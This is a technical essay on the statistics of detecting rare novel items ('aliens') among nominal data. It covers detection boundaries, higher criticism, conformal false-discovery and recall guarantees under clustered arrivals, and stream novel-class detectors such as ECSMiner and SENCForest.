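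*Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) includes a test that ranks the reference and deployment items together and counts how many deployment items come before the first reference item. With m deployment items, c reference items and no novel items, each place at the top goes to a deployment item with a probability of about m/(m + c). If the two samples are the same size, the probability that the first ten items all come from deployment is therefore about 1 in 1,000.

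Suppose again that m = 10,000 and that the aliens outscore all nominal items. The table compares the reference sample size needed to flag the aliens at γ = 0.10 with the size needed to notice them, when the scientist fixes the run length beforehand and accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm.

| Aliens | Reference items needed to identify them | Reference items needed to notice them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,999 | about 2,600 |
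| 3 | 33,333 | about 11,500 |
| 1 | 99,999 | about 90,000 |

Noticing that ten aliens are present takes about a quarter of the data needed to identify them. Noticing a single alien takes almost as much data as identifying it, because both depend on the same score.

### The detection boundary

*Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) gives the standard theory of this problem, building on earlier results by Yuri Ingster and by Jin. One of its motivating examples is the early stage of a bioweapon attack, when a few monitored sites have slightly raised rates of a symptom but none stands out.

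In their model, N items each have a score. Nominal scores follow a standard normal distribution, and alien scores follow the same distribution shifted upwards by μ. All scores are independent. The alien fraction and the shift both depend on N:

α = N^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln N).

β measures rarity. At β = 1/2 there are √N aliens, and at β = 1 there is about one. r measures the strength of the shift. At r = 1 the average alien scores about as high as the highest of N nominal items, so the theory concentrates on values of r below 1.

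For each β between 1/2 and 1 there is a critical value of r, called the *detection boundary*:

- β − 1/2, if β is at most 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is above 3/4

If r is above the boundary, the best possible test's total error probability (false alarms plus misses) approaches zero as N grows. If r is below it, the total approaches one for every test, which is no better than guessing.

Identifying the aliens requires a larger r. Suppose the scientist flags every score above √(2q ln N). Ignoring factors that grow slowly with N, about N^(1 − q) nominal items exceed this threshold, and there are N^(1 − β) aliens. Most of the flagged items are aliens only if q is greater than β, and most of the aliens are flagged only if r is greater than q. She can meet both conditions only if r is greater than β.

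With a million items and about 32 aliens, β is 3/4 and the detection boundary is at r = 1/4, so detecting that aliens are present requires a shift of √(0.5 × 13.8), or about 2.6. Identifying which items are aliens requires r = 3/4, a shift of about 4.6.

Both numbers describe what happens as N goes to infinity, and a million is not enough for the first one to apply. At a shift of 2.6, the aliens raise the number of items above any threshold by at most about half a standard deviation, which nobody could distinguish from chance. A simple rule shows what a million items allow. Suppose the scientist concludes that aliens are present if two or more scores exceed 5. Without aliens, this happens about 3% of the time. With 32 aliens, the probability depends on the shift as follows:

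| Shift | Probability that the rule notices the aliens |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 11% |
| 3.5 | 70% |
| 4.0 | 98% |
| 4.6 | over 99.9% |

Identification is also harder in practice. With a shift of 4.6 and a threshold of 4.6, she would catch half of the aliens, and about one alarm in eight would be false. To catch 95% of them with 10% of alarms false, she would need a shift of about 6.1.

Donoho and Jin point out that the sample size needed becomes enormous near the boundary. At β = 1/2 the boundary is zero, so in theory any positive r is enough. But for r = 0.05, they calculate an expected test statistic of 1.6 with a million items and 2.3 with ten billion. Even the second value is below the 2.5 that chance alone typically produces with ten billion items.

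The shift needed also depends on the shape of the nominal distribution. Huang gives the boundary for a family of distributions that includes the double exponential, in which high scores are much more common than in a normal distribution. With a million items and 32 aliens, the shift has to be about 4.9 standard deviations for the double exponential, compared with 2.6 for the normal. Anomaly scores from real detectors may not be normally distributed, so the figures for the normal distribution can understate the shift needed.

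### Higher criticism

When μ and α are known, the best test compares how likely the data are with and without aliens. In practice they are unknown, but Donoho and Jin proved that a simpler statistic, *higher criticism*, succeeds everywhere above the same boundary without using either value.

The idea comes from a story that John Tukey told in his lecture notes. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague observes that chance alone should produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the gap between the two numbers in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level and take the largest result. If p_(i) is the i-th smallest of N p-values, then

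HC = max over i of √N × (i/N − p_(i)) / √(p_(i) (1 − p_(i))),

where i runs over the smaller p-values, for example the lowest half. Without aliens, HC is typically near √(2 ln ln N), which is 2.3 for a million items.

One of their simulations used a million items with 1,000 aliens and a shift of 2.04. About 233 nominal items score above 3.5, with a standard deviation of 15, as do about 72 aliens. This excess of 4.7 standard deviations is easy to detect, but three quarters of the items above 3.5 are nominal, so flagging them all would be a poor way to find the aliens. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at γ = 0.10 would usually flag fewer than ten items.

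The same count also gives a lower bound on the number of aliens. If 305 items score above 3.5, then with 95% confidence at most about 258 of them are nominal, so at least about 47 are aliens. This bound is valid but far below the true 1,000, because most aliens have ordinary scores. Lee and colleagues mention Magnani and colleagues (2024), who test whether outliers exist and put a lower bound on their number without modeling the scores.

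The threshold of 3.5 is well above the typical alien score of 2.04. Donoho and Jin show that for weak shifts (r below 1/4), scores around 2μ are the most useful, because nominal scores thin out faster than alien scores. The very highest scores are less useful. When β is below 3/4, higher criticism can detect smaller shifts than either a test based on the single highest score or an FDR procedure that counts any alarm as a sign of aliens. When β is 3/4 or more, all three have the same detection boundary.

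In samples of realistic size, higher criticism (HC) is too sensitive to the smallest p-value, which alone pushes HC above 5 in nearly 4% of samples that contain no aliens. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a version that ignores p-values below 1/N. Kotekal raises the broader concern that the statistic needs each item reduced to a single number. For images or other complex data, this may discard information that would have revealed the aliens. Higher criticism also treats items separately, so it doesn't use any similarity between aliens, which group tests can exploit (see "When does clustering make novel classes easier to detect?").

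### When the nominal distribution comes from a sample

To calculate exact p-values, the scientist has to know the nominal distribution, but most deployers only have a reference sample. Huang studies a version of higher criticism that compares the two samples directly:

HC = max over x of √(cN/(c + N)) × (F_0(x) − F_m(x)) / √(H(x)(1 − H(x))).

Here F_0 and F_m are the observed curves, and H is the curve for both samples combined. Huang proves that this test reaches the same detection boundary for the normal distribution and its relatives, even if the user doesn't know which of them applies. The proof requires the reference sample to be at least as large as the deployment sample, and the ratio of their sizes to stay bounded as both grow.

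The boundary is unchanged, but the test loses power at any given sample size. In the example with 1,000 aliens, the excess above a score of 3.5 gives a value of 4.7 if the nominal distribution is known. The value falls to about 3.1 with a million reference items and to about 1.3 with 100,000, which is lower than the level chance alone produces.

*Asymptotics for conformal inference* (Gazin, 2024) calculates the corresponding loss for conformal p-values. With c reference items and m test items, the variance of the share of nominal items flagged at a fixed level grows by a factor of about (c + m)/c. Suppose 10,000 nominal items are tested at a p-value cut-off of 1%. The number of false alarms has an expected value of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10 with unlimited reference data, 14 with 10,000 reference items and 33 with 1,000. Ten additional alarms from aliens would be hard to notice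 in any of these cases, so the search has to focus on smaller p-values.

Dividing by the standard deviation is essential. Huang shows that the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two curves without this division, has no power when aliens are sparse. In the same example, the aliens move the curves apart by at most 0.07 percentage points. Chance differences between samples of a million are about as large near the middle of the distribution, where the curves are noisiest.

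### Experiments with thin contamination

Asadi compared methods for detecting anomalies in a stream at contamination rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, using seven public benchmarks that included network connections, mammography and handwriting. For each benchmark and each of five random seeds, the experiment used 40 clean and 40 contaminated windows of up to 500 items. Each method gave every window one score and was judged by its AUC, the probability that a contaminated window scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance.

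At 20% contamination, nearly all the methods were close to perfect. At 2%, a full window contains ten anomalies, and the methods diverged:

| Method | Mean AUC at 2% contamination |
|---|---|
| Share of items outside every known group | 0.86 |
| Average improbability of the items under the fitted model | 0.86 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0.73 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.60 |
| Classifier trained to separate window from reference | 0.60 |
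| Density difference (LSDD) | 0.54 |

The first two methods score each item against a model of the nominal data, then combine the scores over the window. The others compare the window as a whole with a reference sample, and ten items out of 500 barely change the result.

The first method's success is consistent with the theory. The method fits a mixture of normal distributions to the nominal data and counts the items that lie outside the 99% region of every component. If the model is right, about five nominal items in a window of 500 fall outside by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Ten anomalies that all fall outside raise the count by about 4.5 standard deviations. The method is essentially using Tukey's statistic at a single level of 1%.

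A single level is not enough when aliens are much rarer. At α = 0.1%, a window of 500 items usually contains no aliens. The window would need about 90,000 items for aliens to raise the count by three standard deviations, and this size grows as 1/α², as it does for the recall guarantee. Higher criticism can do better if some aliens have extreme scores, because it also searches levels far below 1%.

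The share of items outside every group can also miss changes in the proportions of the known groups. When Asadi altered those proportions without adding anomalies, the share's AUC on the three cleanest cases was 0.47 or lower, while MMD scored 0.98 or higher on all seven benchmarks. Missing such changes is partly an advantage for a scientist looking for new species, since a familiar species becoming more common should not raise an alarm. But the share also misses aliens that fall inside a known group. AUC only measures how well a method ranks windows, so a deployer would still have to choose an alarm threshold and check how often clean windows exceed it.

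## What do bursts and clusters do to the guarantees?

Insects of one species often hatch together, so a net that holds one unfamiliar larva may hold twenty. A simple model of such a burst first draws a cause at random, such as a hatch of a particular species. The cause then produces b aliens whose scores lie close to a level typical of that cause. Bursts are independent of each other, but a threshold tends to catch most of a burst or miss most of it. The *within-burst correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly aliens from one burst tend to be caught or missed together. At ρ = 0, aliens from the same burst are no more alike than aliens from different bursts, and at ρ = 1 the threshold catches all of them or none.

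### Fewer independent observations

Suppose a taxonomist has identified N aliens and counts how many fall below a threshold. Let v be the variance of a single alien's outcome (1 for a miss, 0 for a catch). Within one burst, the b aliens contribute bv to the variance of the count, and the b(b − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρv each. The total is bv(1 + (b − 1)ρ), compared with bv for independent aliens. The N aliens are therefore worth only

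N / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Survey statisticians call the denominator the *design effect*. With 1,000 aliens in bursts of 20 and ρ = 0.9, it is 1 + 19 × 0.9 = 18.1, so the 1,000 aliens are worth about 55. If the true miss rate is 5%, the standard deviation of the observed miss rate rises from 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

| Aliens per burst | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
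| 5 | 714 | 333 | 217 |
| 20 | 345 | 95 | 55 |
| 100 | 92 | 20 | 11 |

Each entry is the number of independent aliens equivalent to 1,000 clustered ones. Larger bursts hardly help, because for a given ρ this number can't exceed the number of bursts divided by ρ. Fifty bursts with ρ = 0.9 are equivalent to at most 56 independent aliens, whether each burst contains 20 larvae or 20,000.

Bursts also make the number of aliens in the mixture sample vary more, which is a problem for Liu and colleagues' algorithm because it relies on a given α. With α = 1%, the algorithm treats a sample of 100,000 specimens as containing 1,000 aliens. If aliens arrive independently, the actual number has a standard deviation of about 32. If they arrive in about 50 bursts of 20, the standard deviation is about 141.

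If the sample happens to contain 1,140 aliens, the algorithm still targets 95% of 1,000, so with a good detector it stops at about 950, a recall of 83%. If the sample contains only 860, the given α is too high, and even a perfect detector would flag about 64% of nominal specimens.

For α = 1%, f = 1.4% and a margin of 5 percentage points, adding both effects raises the earlier rough estimate of the sample size from 410,000 to roughly 2.3 million specimens per sample.

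One remedy is to keep one randomly chosen specimen from each net. If the nets are independent of each other, so are the remaining specimens, and the original proof applies again. But nobody knows in advance which specimens are aliens, so the thinning can't be limited to them. Suppose the 100,000 specimens come from 1,000 nets of 100, and 50 of these nets each contain a burst of 20 aliens. The thinned sample has 1,000 specimens and only about ten aliens, far fewer than the effective count of 55 in the full data. Liu and colleagues' theorem would require 34.6 million nets for each sample. The remedy also fails if one hatch spreads over several nets, because the nets are then not independent.

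Concentration bounds for dependent data do not require discarding specimens. For a threshold fixed in advance, the share of a net's specimens above the threshold lies between 0 and 1, so Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality limits the error of the average share over independent nets. It has the same form as Massart's inequality, with the number of nets in place of the number of specimens. This allows any dependence within a net, but the formal requirement is again about 34.6 million nets, however many specimens each contains.

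Bin Yu's 1994 method allows for dependence between the nets themselves. It cuts the stream into consecutive blocks and analyses every other block as if these were independent. It needs a bound on how fast dependence fades, and it adds a term to the probability of failure for the dependence that remains between those blocks. If dependence lasts about a month, each block must be about a month long, so a year of data yields only six blocks to analyse.

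### When calibration misses the bursts

Suppose a year's aliens arrive in five equally sized bursts at independent random times, and a team uses one month of data as its mixture sample. The probability that this month contains no burst is (11/12)⁵, or about 65%.

In a month without aliens, the mixture curve is the same as the nominal curve. If the team gives the algorithm the correct annual value of α, the formula estimates F_a as F_0, so the algorithm sets a threshold that 95% of nominal specimens exceed.

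There is a 29% chance that the month contains exactly one burst. A fifth of the year's aliens then fall into a twelfth of the year's specimens, so that month's proportion of aliens is 2.4 times the annual average. The algorithm stops once it has caught 95% of the number expected from the annual average, which with a good detector is only about 40% of the aliens present. An α′ high enough for such a month would protect recall, but in an average month it would be 2.4 times too high and would make even a perfect detector flag about 90% of nominal specimens.

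A longer calibration period makes it more likely that the team records at least one burst, and the chance reaches 95% after about five and a half months. But a threshold fitted to one or two bursts gives little assurance of catching the next one, which may come from a class nobody has seen yet. Even if the team records all five bursts and its threshold catches every one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of future bursts it would miss is still 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 bursts without a miss, or about twelve years of data. This calculation assumes that future causes come from the same population as past ones.

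### Recall per item, per burst and per class

The recall guarantee counts every alien equally, so one abundant species can hide the loss of several rare ones. *Recall per burst* is the share of bursts in which at least one alien raises an alarm, and *recall per class* is the same share for novel classes. In the following example, 1,000 aliens belong to five unfamiliar species:

| Species | Bursts | Aliens in total | Aliens that raise an alarm |
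|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 960 | 960 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Recall per item is 97%, which meets a 95% target. Recall per burst is 9 out of 12, or 75%, and recall per class is 2 out of 5, or 40%. This result may be good enough for estimating how common unfamiliar insects are, but a search for new species would have missed three of the five.

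The Finnish test set has the same problem on a smaller scale. With 72 aliens, a recall of 95% allows three misses. These could be three specimens of a common newcomer, or the only specimens of three different species.

### Calibrating on whole bursts

To guarantee anything about the next burst, a method must treat bursts as its unit of data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) introduced *hierarchical conformal prediction*, which does this for grouped data. It assumes that the groups are exchangeable with each other, and that the items within each group are too. The method was designed to predict outcomes, such as the result of the first student from a new school, but the same argument can be used to set an alarm threshold.

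Suppose a taxonomist has identified the aliens in K past bursts. Each burst gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its aliens, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) is reserved for the next burst. The method counts this reserved weight as missed because the next burst's scores are unknown. It then sets the highest threshold that keeps the total missed weight at or below q. An alien drawn at random from the next burst then raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − q.

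For q = 5%, the weight of the next burst alone exceeds the limit unless K, the number of past bursts, is at least 19. With fewer, the only valid threshold flags everything, even if each burst contained thousands of larvae. With exactly 19, the threshold must catch every alien in all of them, and with 59 it may miss the equivalent of two whole bursts. At five bursts a year, a team needs nearly four years to collect 19.

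*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) gives the known upper limit on this method's recall. If no two scores are equal, recall exceeds its target by at most 2/(K + 1), where K is the number of bursts. With 99 bursts and a target of 95%, recall is therefore at most 97%. With 19 bursts the limit is above 100% and so uninformative, and the method's extra caution can cause many false alarms.

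The guarantee is an average over bursts, so a threshold that catches all of 19 bursts and misses all of a twentieth still meets it. The average weights small and large bursts equally, but a species with many bursts still counts for more than a species with one.

To give species equal weight, a team can use past novel classes as the groups instead. The 24 unfamiliar classes in the Finnish test set would be just enough for a 95% target. The threshold could miss at most a quarter of one class, for example one specimen of a species with four. The guarantee assumes that the unfamiliar species of later years resemble those of 2022. It also applies only to a detector trained without these 24 classes, because they are no longer novel once the team adds them to the training data.

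A team without such records could withhold some known species from training and use them as aliens, but the detector would then keep raising alarms for those species. The known species may also represent the unknown ones poorly, since rare species are more likely to be missing from the training data.

Mallick and colleagues extend the method to a group that has already supplied a few items, such as a burst whose first larvae a taxonomist has identified. These items can't simply join the calibration data, because the new group is incomplete and the others are not. The researchers restore the symmetry in four steps:

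1. Keep only the past groups that are larger than the number of items already seen from the new group. The smaller ones can help to train a general model.
2. Pick one of the remaining groups at random, assign its size to the new group, and remove it from the calibration data.
3. Use half of the first items from each group, including the new one, to adapt the scores to that group.
4. Calibrate on the rest, counting only the unseen part of the new group as missed.

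If bursts contain 20 aliens and ten of the current burst are already identified, this reduces the number of past bursts needed for a 95% target from 19 to 14. But the method also assumes that the size of a group reveals nothing about its contents. Insects could easily violate this assumption, for example if the species that hatch in the largest numbers are also the smallest and hardest to tell apart.

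### Why clustered aliens leave the false-alarm guarantee intact

The guarantee on the false discovery rate still holds when aliens arrive in bursts. This is because, with the scores of all other test items held fixed, a nominal test specimen's p-value remains valid as long as the specimen is interchangeable with the reference specimens. This is true whether the aliens come from twenty unrelated species or from one hatch.

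The published theorems differ in what they assume. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that all items are independent, including aliens, although the central step of their proof uses only the interchangeability described above. Bates and colleagues require independence only for the nominal items. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, assume less, requiring only that the reference items and the nominal test items be exchangeable given the aliens.

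This condition allows some dependence among nominal items. In one of Marandon and colleagues' examples, a single random disturbance shifts every item in both the reference sample and the test set, as a badly adjusted camera could if the whole survey used it. The disturbance moves all the scores together, so it doesn't change their ranking.

They simulated this with 1,000 reference items and 100 test items, ten of them aliens, at an FDR level of 20%. They compared two versions of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, both of which estimate the share of nominal items from the data. The version that calculated p-values from the exact nominal distribution greatly exceeded the 20% level when the correlation was high. The conformal version stayed within that level at every correlation tested, although it calculated p-values from only the reference sample.

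The words "given the aliens" matter because the cause of a burst can also affect familiar specimens caught nearby. A flood that washes a dozen strange larvae into a net may also coat the familiar specimens in it with silt and raise their anomaly scores. The reference specimens have no silt, so the p-values for those familiar specimens are too small and the guarantee fails.

Bursts still make recall erratic. If ρ is high, the procedure may flag a whole burst one week and miss a whole burst the next, with the same FDR guarantee in both weeks. Marandon and colleagues' results on the best possible scores also assume that all items are independent.

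### Testing a whole net at once

A scientist can also test each net as a whole for aliens. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2026) develops one such method. Similarity between aliens can make detection easier (see "When does clustering make novel classes easier to detect?"), but group tests are more sensitive to dependence than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

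Fisher's combination test, a standard way to pool evidence, sums the logarithms of the p-values. Bates and colleagues show that the log p-values of any two nominal items have a correlation of 1/(c + 2), where c is the number of reference items, because they share a reference sample. These small correlations add up. With three times as many test items as reference items, the design-effect formula gives the sum about four times the variance it would have if the p-values were independent. With that ratio and large samples, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of reference samples, the rate exceeds about 72%. Bates and colleagues provide a corrected version of the test.

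Bursts are a problem for tests that tolerate a certain share of aliens. In *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025) consider a hospital that wants to buy X-ray images from other hospitals and to avoid suppliers whose share of aliens exceeds a chosen limit. They compute p-values by treating the number of aliens in a batch as binomial, which assumes that whether one item is an alien doesn't depend on the others.

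Suppose the limit is 1% and a supplier's long-run share of aliens is exactly 1%. If aliens arrive independently, a batch of 1,000 contains 20 or more of them about 0.3% of the time. If they arrive in bursts of 20, this happens in about 39% of batches, so the test would often reject an acceptable supplier. This problem disappears with a limit of zero, because the test then only checks whether any aliens are present.

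### Clustered nominal items

Clusters of nominal items can break the false-alarm guarantee completely. Suppose a camera takes 100 almost identical frames of each specimen. The reference sample has 1,000 frames of ten nominal specimens, and the test set has 1,000 frames of ten other nominal specimens.

A frame that outscores the whole reference sample gets a p-value of 1/1,001, but the chance that a given new specimen outscores the ten reference specimens is 1 in 11. The highest-scoring of the 20 specimens is in the test set half the time, and all 100 of its frames then get this p-value. With γ = 0.10, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for 100 alarms among 1,000 frames is 0.01, so the procedure flags all 100. The FDR is therefore about 50% instead of the guaranteed 10%.

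Repetition in the test set alone is less harmful. If the reference specimens are all different and each test specimen appears in 100 identical frames, the p-values keep the positive dependence that the procedure requires. The FDR stays below γ on average, but false alarms come in groups of 100. If the frames are similar but not identical, the theorems of Bates and Marandon no longer apply, and the FDR depends on how the frames are similar.

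Keeping one frame per specimen solves the problem of repeated frames and loses almost no information. Keeping one item per cluster loses much more when the clusters are large and varied. If specimens from the same lake resemble each other, the lake is the independent unit, and keeping one specimen per lake shrinks a reference sample from 13 lakes to 13 specimens.

Hierarchical p-values keep all the specimens by replacing the count of higher-scoring reference items with a sum over groups:

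p = (1 + sum over groups of the share of items that score at least as high) / (K + 1).

With 13 lakes, the smallest possible p-value is still 1/14, or about 0.07. At γ = 0.10, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could then flag either no test specimens or at least 71% of them. Adding specimens from the same lakes would not change this.

Even with enough groups, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure hasn't been proven to control the FDR with such p-values. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, call p-value methods for grouped data heuristic. They use e-values instead and prove that their method controls the FDR. Of their two ways to construct e-values, one uses random subsampling, and the other gives the same result every time but tends to have slightly less power.

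Lee and Ren's proof is for a different task, selecting promising candidates from new groups, such as job applicants from several regions. It assumes that the new groups, including their promising candidates, are exchangeable with the labelled ones. In novelty detection, a net with aliens in it is not exchangeable with purely nominal nets, so applying their method there would require a new proof.

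## When does clustering make novel classes easier to detect?

When aliens arrive in bursts, a recall guarantee has fewer independent examples to rest on, but the aliens' resemblance to one another is evidence that they belong to a new class. One odd-looking larva may be a damaged specimen of a familiar species, but thirty that look alike are more likely to be a new species. Researchers who study data streams, in which items arrive continuously, treat a cluster of similar outliers as the sign of a new class.

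Clustering can make a few aliens noticeable that would otherwise be lost among false alarms, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a detector flags 1% of nominal specimens, so that 2,000 specimens produce about 20 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Five additional alarms from aliens would be hard to notice in the total. Now suppose the range of possible appearances is divided into 100 cells, and each false alarm is equally likely to fall into any of them, independently of the others. Each cell then receives 0.2 false alarms on average, and the probability that at least one cell receives five or more is about 1 in 4,000. If the five flagged aliens all fall into one cell, they stand out clearly.

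Clustering makes novel classes easier to detect only if the false alarms are scattered. If familiar specimens also produce outliers that resemble each other, a cluster is much weaker evidence of a novel class.

### How ECSMiner finds a new class

Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009) built an algorithm called ECSMiner on this idea, in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*. It keeps six classifiers, each of which has learned from a different labelled chunk of 2,000 items. It then works as follows:

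1. **Map the known classes.** The algorithm groups each training chunk into 50 clusters and stores the centre and radius of each. The radius extends to the farthest item in the cluster, so the clusters form spheres that cover the known classes.
2. **Hold back the outliers.** An item that falls within the spheres of at least one classifier gets a known class immediately. An item outside the spheres of all six goes into a buffer.
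3. **Score the buffer.** The algorithm checks whether each outlier is closer to other outliers or to a known class.
4. **Declare a new class.** If more than h outliers are closer to each other, and all six classifiers agree on this, the algorithm declares a new class and labels those outliers as novel.

The score for an item x is

s(x) = [D_known(x) − D_out(x)] / max(D_known(x), D_out(x)).

D_out(x) is the average distance from x to its h nearest fellow outliers. D_known(x) is the average distance from x to the h nearest items in the closest known class. Masud and colleagues use a default of h = 50 and call this parameter q, but here q is the tolerated miss rate.

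The score lies between −1 and 1. A larva whose average distance is 2 to its nearest fellow outliers and 8 to the nearest known class scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. An isolated outlier with distances of 9 and 6 scores (6 − 9)/9, or about −0.33. To save time and memory, ECSMiner also groups the buffered items into clusters and computes an approximate score for each cluster.

T_c is the longest the algorithm may wait before it classifies an item, and T_l is the delay before the item's true label arrives, both counted in arriving items. T_c has to be shorter than T_l, since otherwise the user could wait for the labels. In the main experiments, T_c was 400 and T_l was 1,000. If the algorithm hasn't declared a new class by the time an outlier reaches T_c, it assigns the outlier to a known class, but the outlier can stay in the buffer as evidence until 2,000 items have arrived after it.

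Because of these limits, the arrival pattern matters. The next table assumes that every alien of one new class enters the buffer and that the algorithm needs 51 of them. It leaves out classifier updates and the minimum interval of 50 arrivals between checks.

| Share of the stream while the class arrives | Arrivals before detection | Aliens already given a known class |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (an unbroken burst) | 51 | 0 |
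| 10% | 510 | 11 |
| 5% | 1,020 | 31 |
| 2% | Never | All of them |

At 2%, the oldest aliens leave the buffer before the fifty-first arrives, so ECSMiner can learn the class only from labels. A burst therefore helps both because its members look alike and because enough of them arrive before the oldest leave the buffer.

### Results for ECSMiner

Masud and colleagues compared ECSMiner with OLINDDA, an earlier clustering method. OLINDDA recognises only one "normal" class, so they ran a separate copy for each known class. The table shows the results with decision trees as classifiers. SynCN is synthetic data with 20 classes, KDD contains network connections and attacks, and Forest Cover describes types of forest.

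| Data | Novel items missed: ECSMiner | Novel items missed: OLINDDA | Known items called novel: ECSMiner | Known items called novel: OLINDDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynCN | 0.0% | 26.5% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| KDD | 1.0% | 13.2% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Forest Cover | 0.2% | 30.7% | 3.0% | 1.1% |

With nearest-neighbour classifiers, ECSMiner missed 5.9% of the novel items in KDD and 8.4% in Forest Cover. Masud and colleagues attribute OLINDDA's misses to its assumptions that normal data fill a sphere and that a new class is at least as dense as normal data. A version that used one copy of OLINDDA for all known classes missed 70% to 97% of novel items, because it absorbed each new class into its model of normal data until the model was too general.

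These are good results, but novel items were plentiful. ECSMiner missed only 15 of the 12,226 novel items among the first 100,000 items in Forest Cover. About 12% of those items were novel, some 30 times the Finnish rate. The researchers had also arranged the data so that each chunk contained only two or three classes, and had tuned the algorithm's settings for good overall performance. Values of h from 20 to 100 worked best. With a smaller h, more known items passed as a new class, and with a much larger h, ECSMiner missed classes that had too few items in a chunk.

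### What MINAS and SENCForest wait for

MINAS, by de Faria, de Leon Ferreira Carvalho and Gama (2016), also sets unknown items aside and looks for groups among them. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025), it forms small clusters once its short-term memory is full, then checks whether they are valid. *DenDrift* (2021) explains that MINAS treats a valid cluster as a change in a known class if its centre is close to the nearest known cluster, and as a novel class if its centre is far away.

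*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) uses MINAS and ECSMiner as baselines on streams whose number of classes grows over time. Neither baseline gets labels after the first chunk, although ECSMiner normally relies on later labels to update its classifiers. The paper describes a novel share of 5% as an extreme case, but that is more than ten times the Finnish rate.

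SENCForest labels every item immediately, so a single item from a new class can raise an alarm before a cluster forms. *Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes* (Mu, Ting and Zhou, 2016) introduced the algorithm, which extends the Isolation Forest to separate unusual members of known classes from members of a new one. In each tree, the algorithm draws a ball around the training items in each region that contains unusual items. A new item that lands in such a region but outside the ball counts as novel for that tree, and the trees then vote. The algorithm updates its model only after collecting 250 items labelled novel.

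In the main tests, Mu and colleagues mixed the new class evenly with the known ones, so it did not arrive in bursts. The first 1,000 items came in equal proportions from two known classes and a new one (about 33% novel), and the next 1,500 from three known classes and another new one (about 25% novel). SENCForest had the highest F-measure, which combines precision and recall, on all five data sets.

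When Mu and colleagues also retested ECSMiner, its results on KDD and Forest Cover were consistent with those of Masud and colleagues. It did poorly on the other three data sets, even though it received true labels during the stream and SENCForest did not. Mu and colleagues used different settings from the original ones (h = 5 and chunks of 250 items), which may explain part of the gap.

SENCForest's updates become a problem when novel items are rare. Suppose it catches every alien and also flags 1% of nominal specimens. At the Finnish rate of 0.4%, about 180 of the 250 items in its buffer would be nominal. The algorithm adds the whole buffer to its model as one new class, without checking whether the items resemble each other.

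### When a cluster is missing or misleading

A method that requires a cluster cannot detect a lone alien. The Finnish test set has 72 aliens in 24 classes, so no alien class can have more than 49 specimens. With h = 50, ECSMiner could not detect any of these classes on its own. With h = 20, it could detect at most two. Several unfamiliar species might still be detected together if they resembled each other more than they resembled any known species, but ECSMiner would report them as a single group.

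Novel items that resemble a known class never enter ECSMiner's buffer, because an item is assigned to a known class if it falls inside the spheres of just one classifier. A single stray training item can also make a sphere much larger. Masud and colleagues found that using more than six classifiers increased the share of novel items missed, because all of them have to agree on a new class. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes this family of methods as relying on clusters in regions where no data appeared before.

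Duplicates cause the opposite error. A hundred nearly identical frames of one damaged larva have scores close to 1, so ECSMiner declares a new class from a single specimen of a known class. Keeping one frame per specimen fixes this too.

A known class can also form a new cluster if its appearance changes. An earlier paper, *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams* (Masud, Gao and colleagues, 2009), lists three reasons why a known item may look like an outlier: noise, a shift in its class, and too little training data. Requiring all six classifiers to flag an item as an outlier removes many such cases. It does not help if the survey's lighting changes overnight, because all six were trained on the old images.

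ECSMiner never flagged a known item as novel on SynC, a synthetic stream with changing classes but no new ones. But the changes only moved the boundary between two classes while the items kept coming from the same distribution, so no class moved into an empty region. SynCN is a better test because its classes do move. ECSMiner flagged 0.02% of known items in SynCN as novel. However, the classes moved at a constant rate while the classifiers received new labels, so this result does not cover a sudden shift.

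None of these methods has a proven lower bound on recall. In the earlier paper, Masud and colleagues say they can prove that a new class exists if and only if enough outliers have positive scores. That result assumes that every item is closer to its own class than to any other, which fails for a cryptic species or a shifted known class. It also gives no probability of missing an alien or of declaring a false class, so users have to choose h by experiment. The calculation with 100 cells gave an error probability because it made an assumption about how false alarms are distributed.

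### Classes that leave and return

*Recurring classes* disappear for a while and then come back, such as an insect species that hatches every May. ECSMiner treats a class as novel if none of its current classifiers was trained on it. When only the oldest classifier was trained on a class, ECSMiner treats the class as outdated and deletes that classifier. If the class returns, ECSMiner labels it novel again. Its six classifiers are trained on 12,000 items in total, which is less than one year of the Finnish survey, so it could label the same species novel every spring.

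Some of the items counted as novel in the experiments probably belong to classes the system had learned earlier and forgotten, since attacks in the KDD data appear and disappear frequently and Forest Cover has only seven classes.

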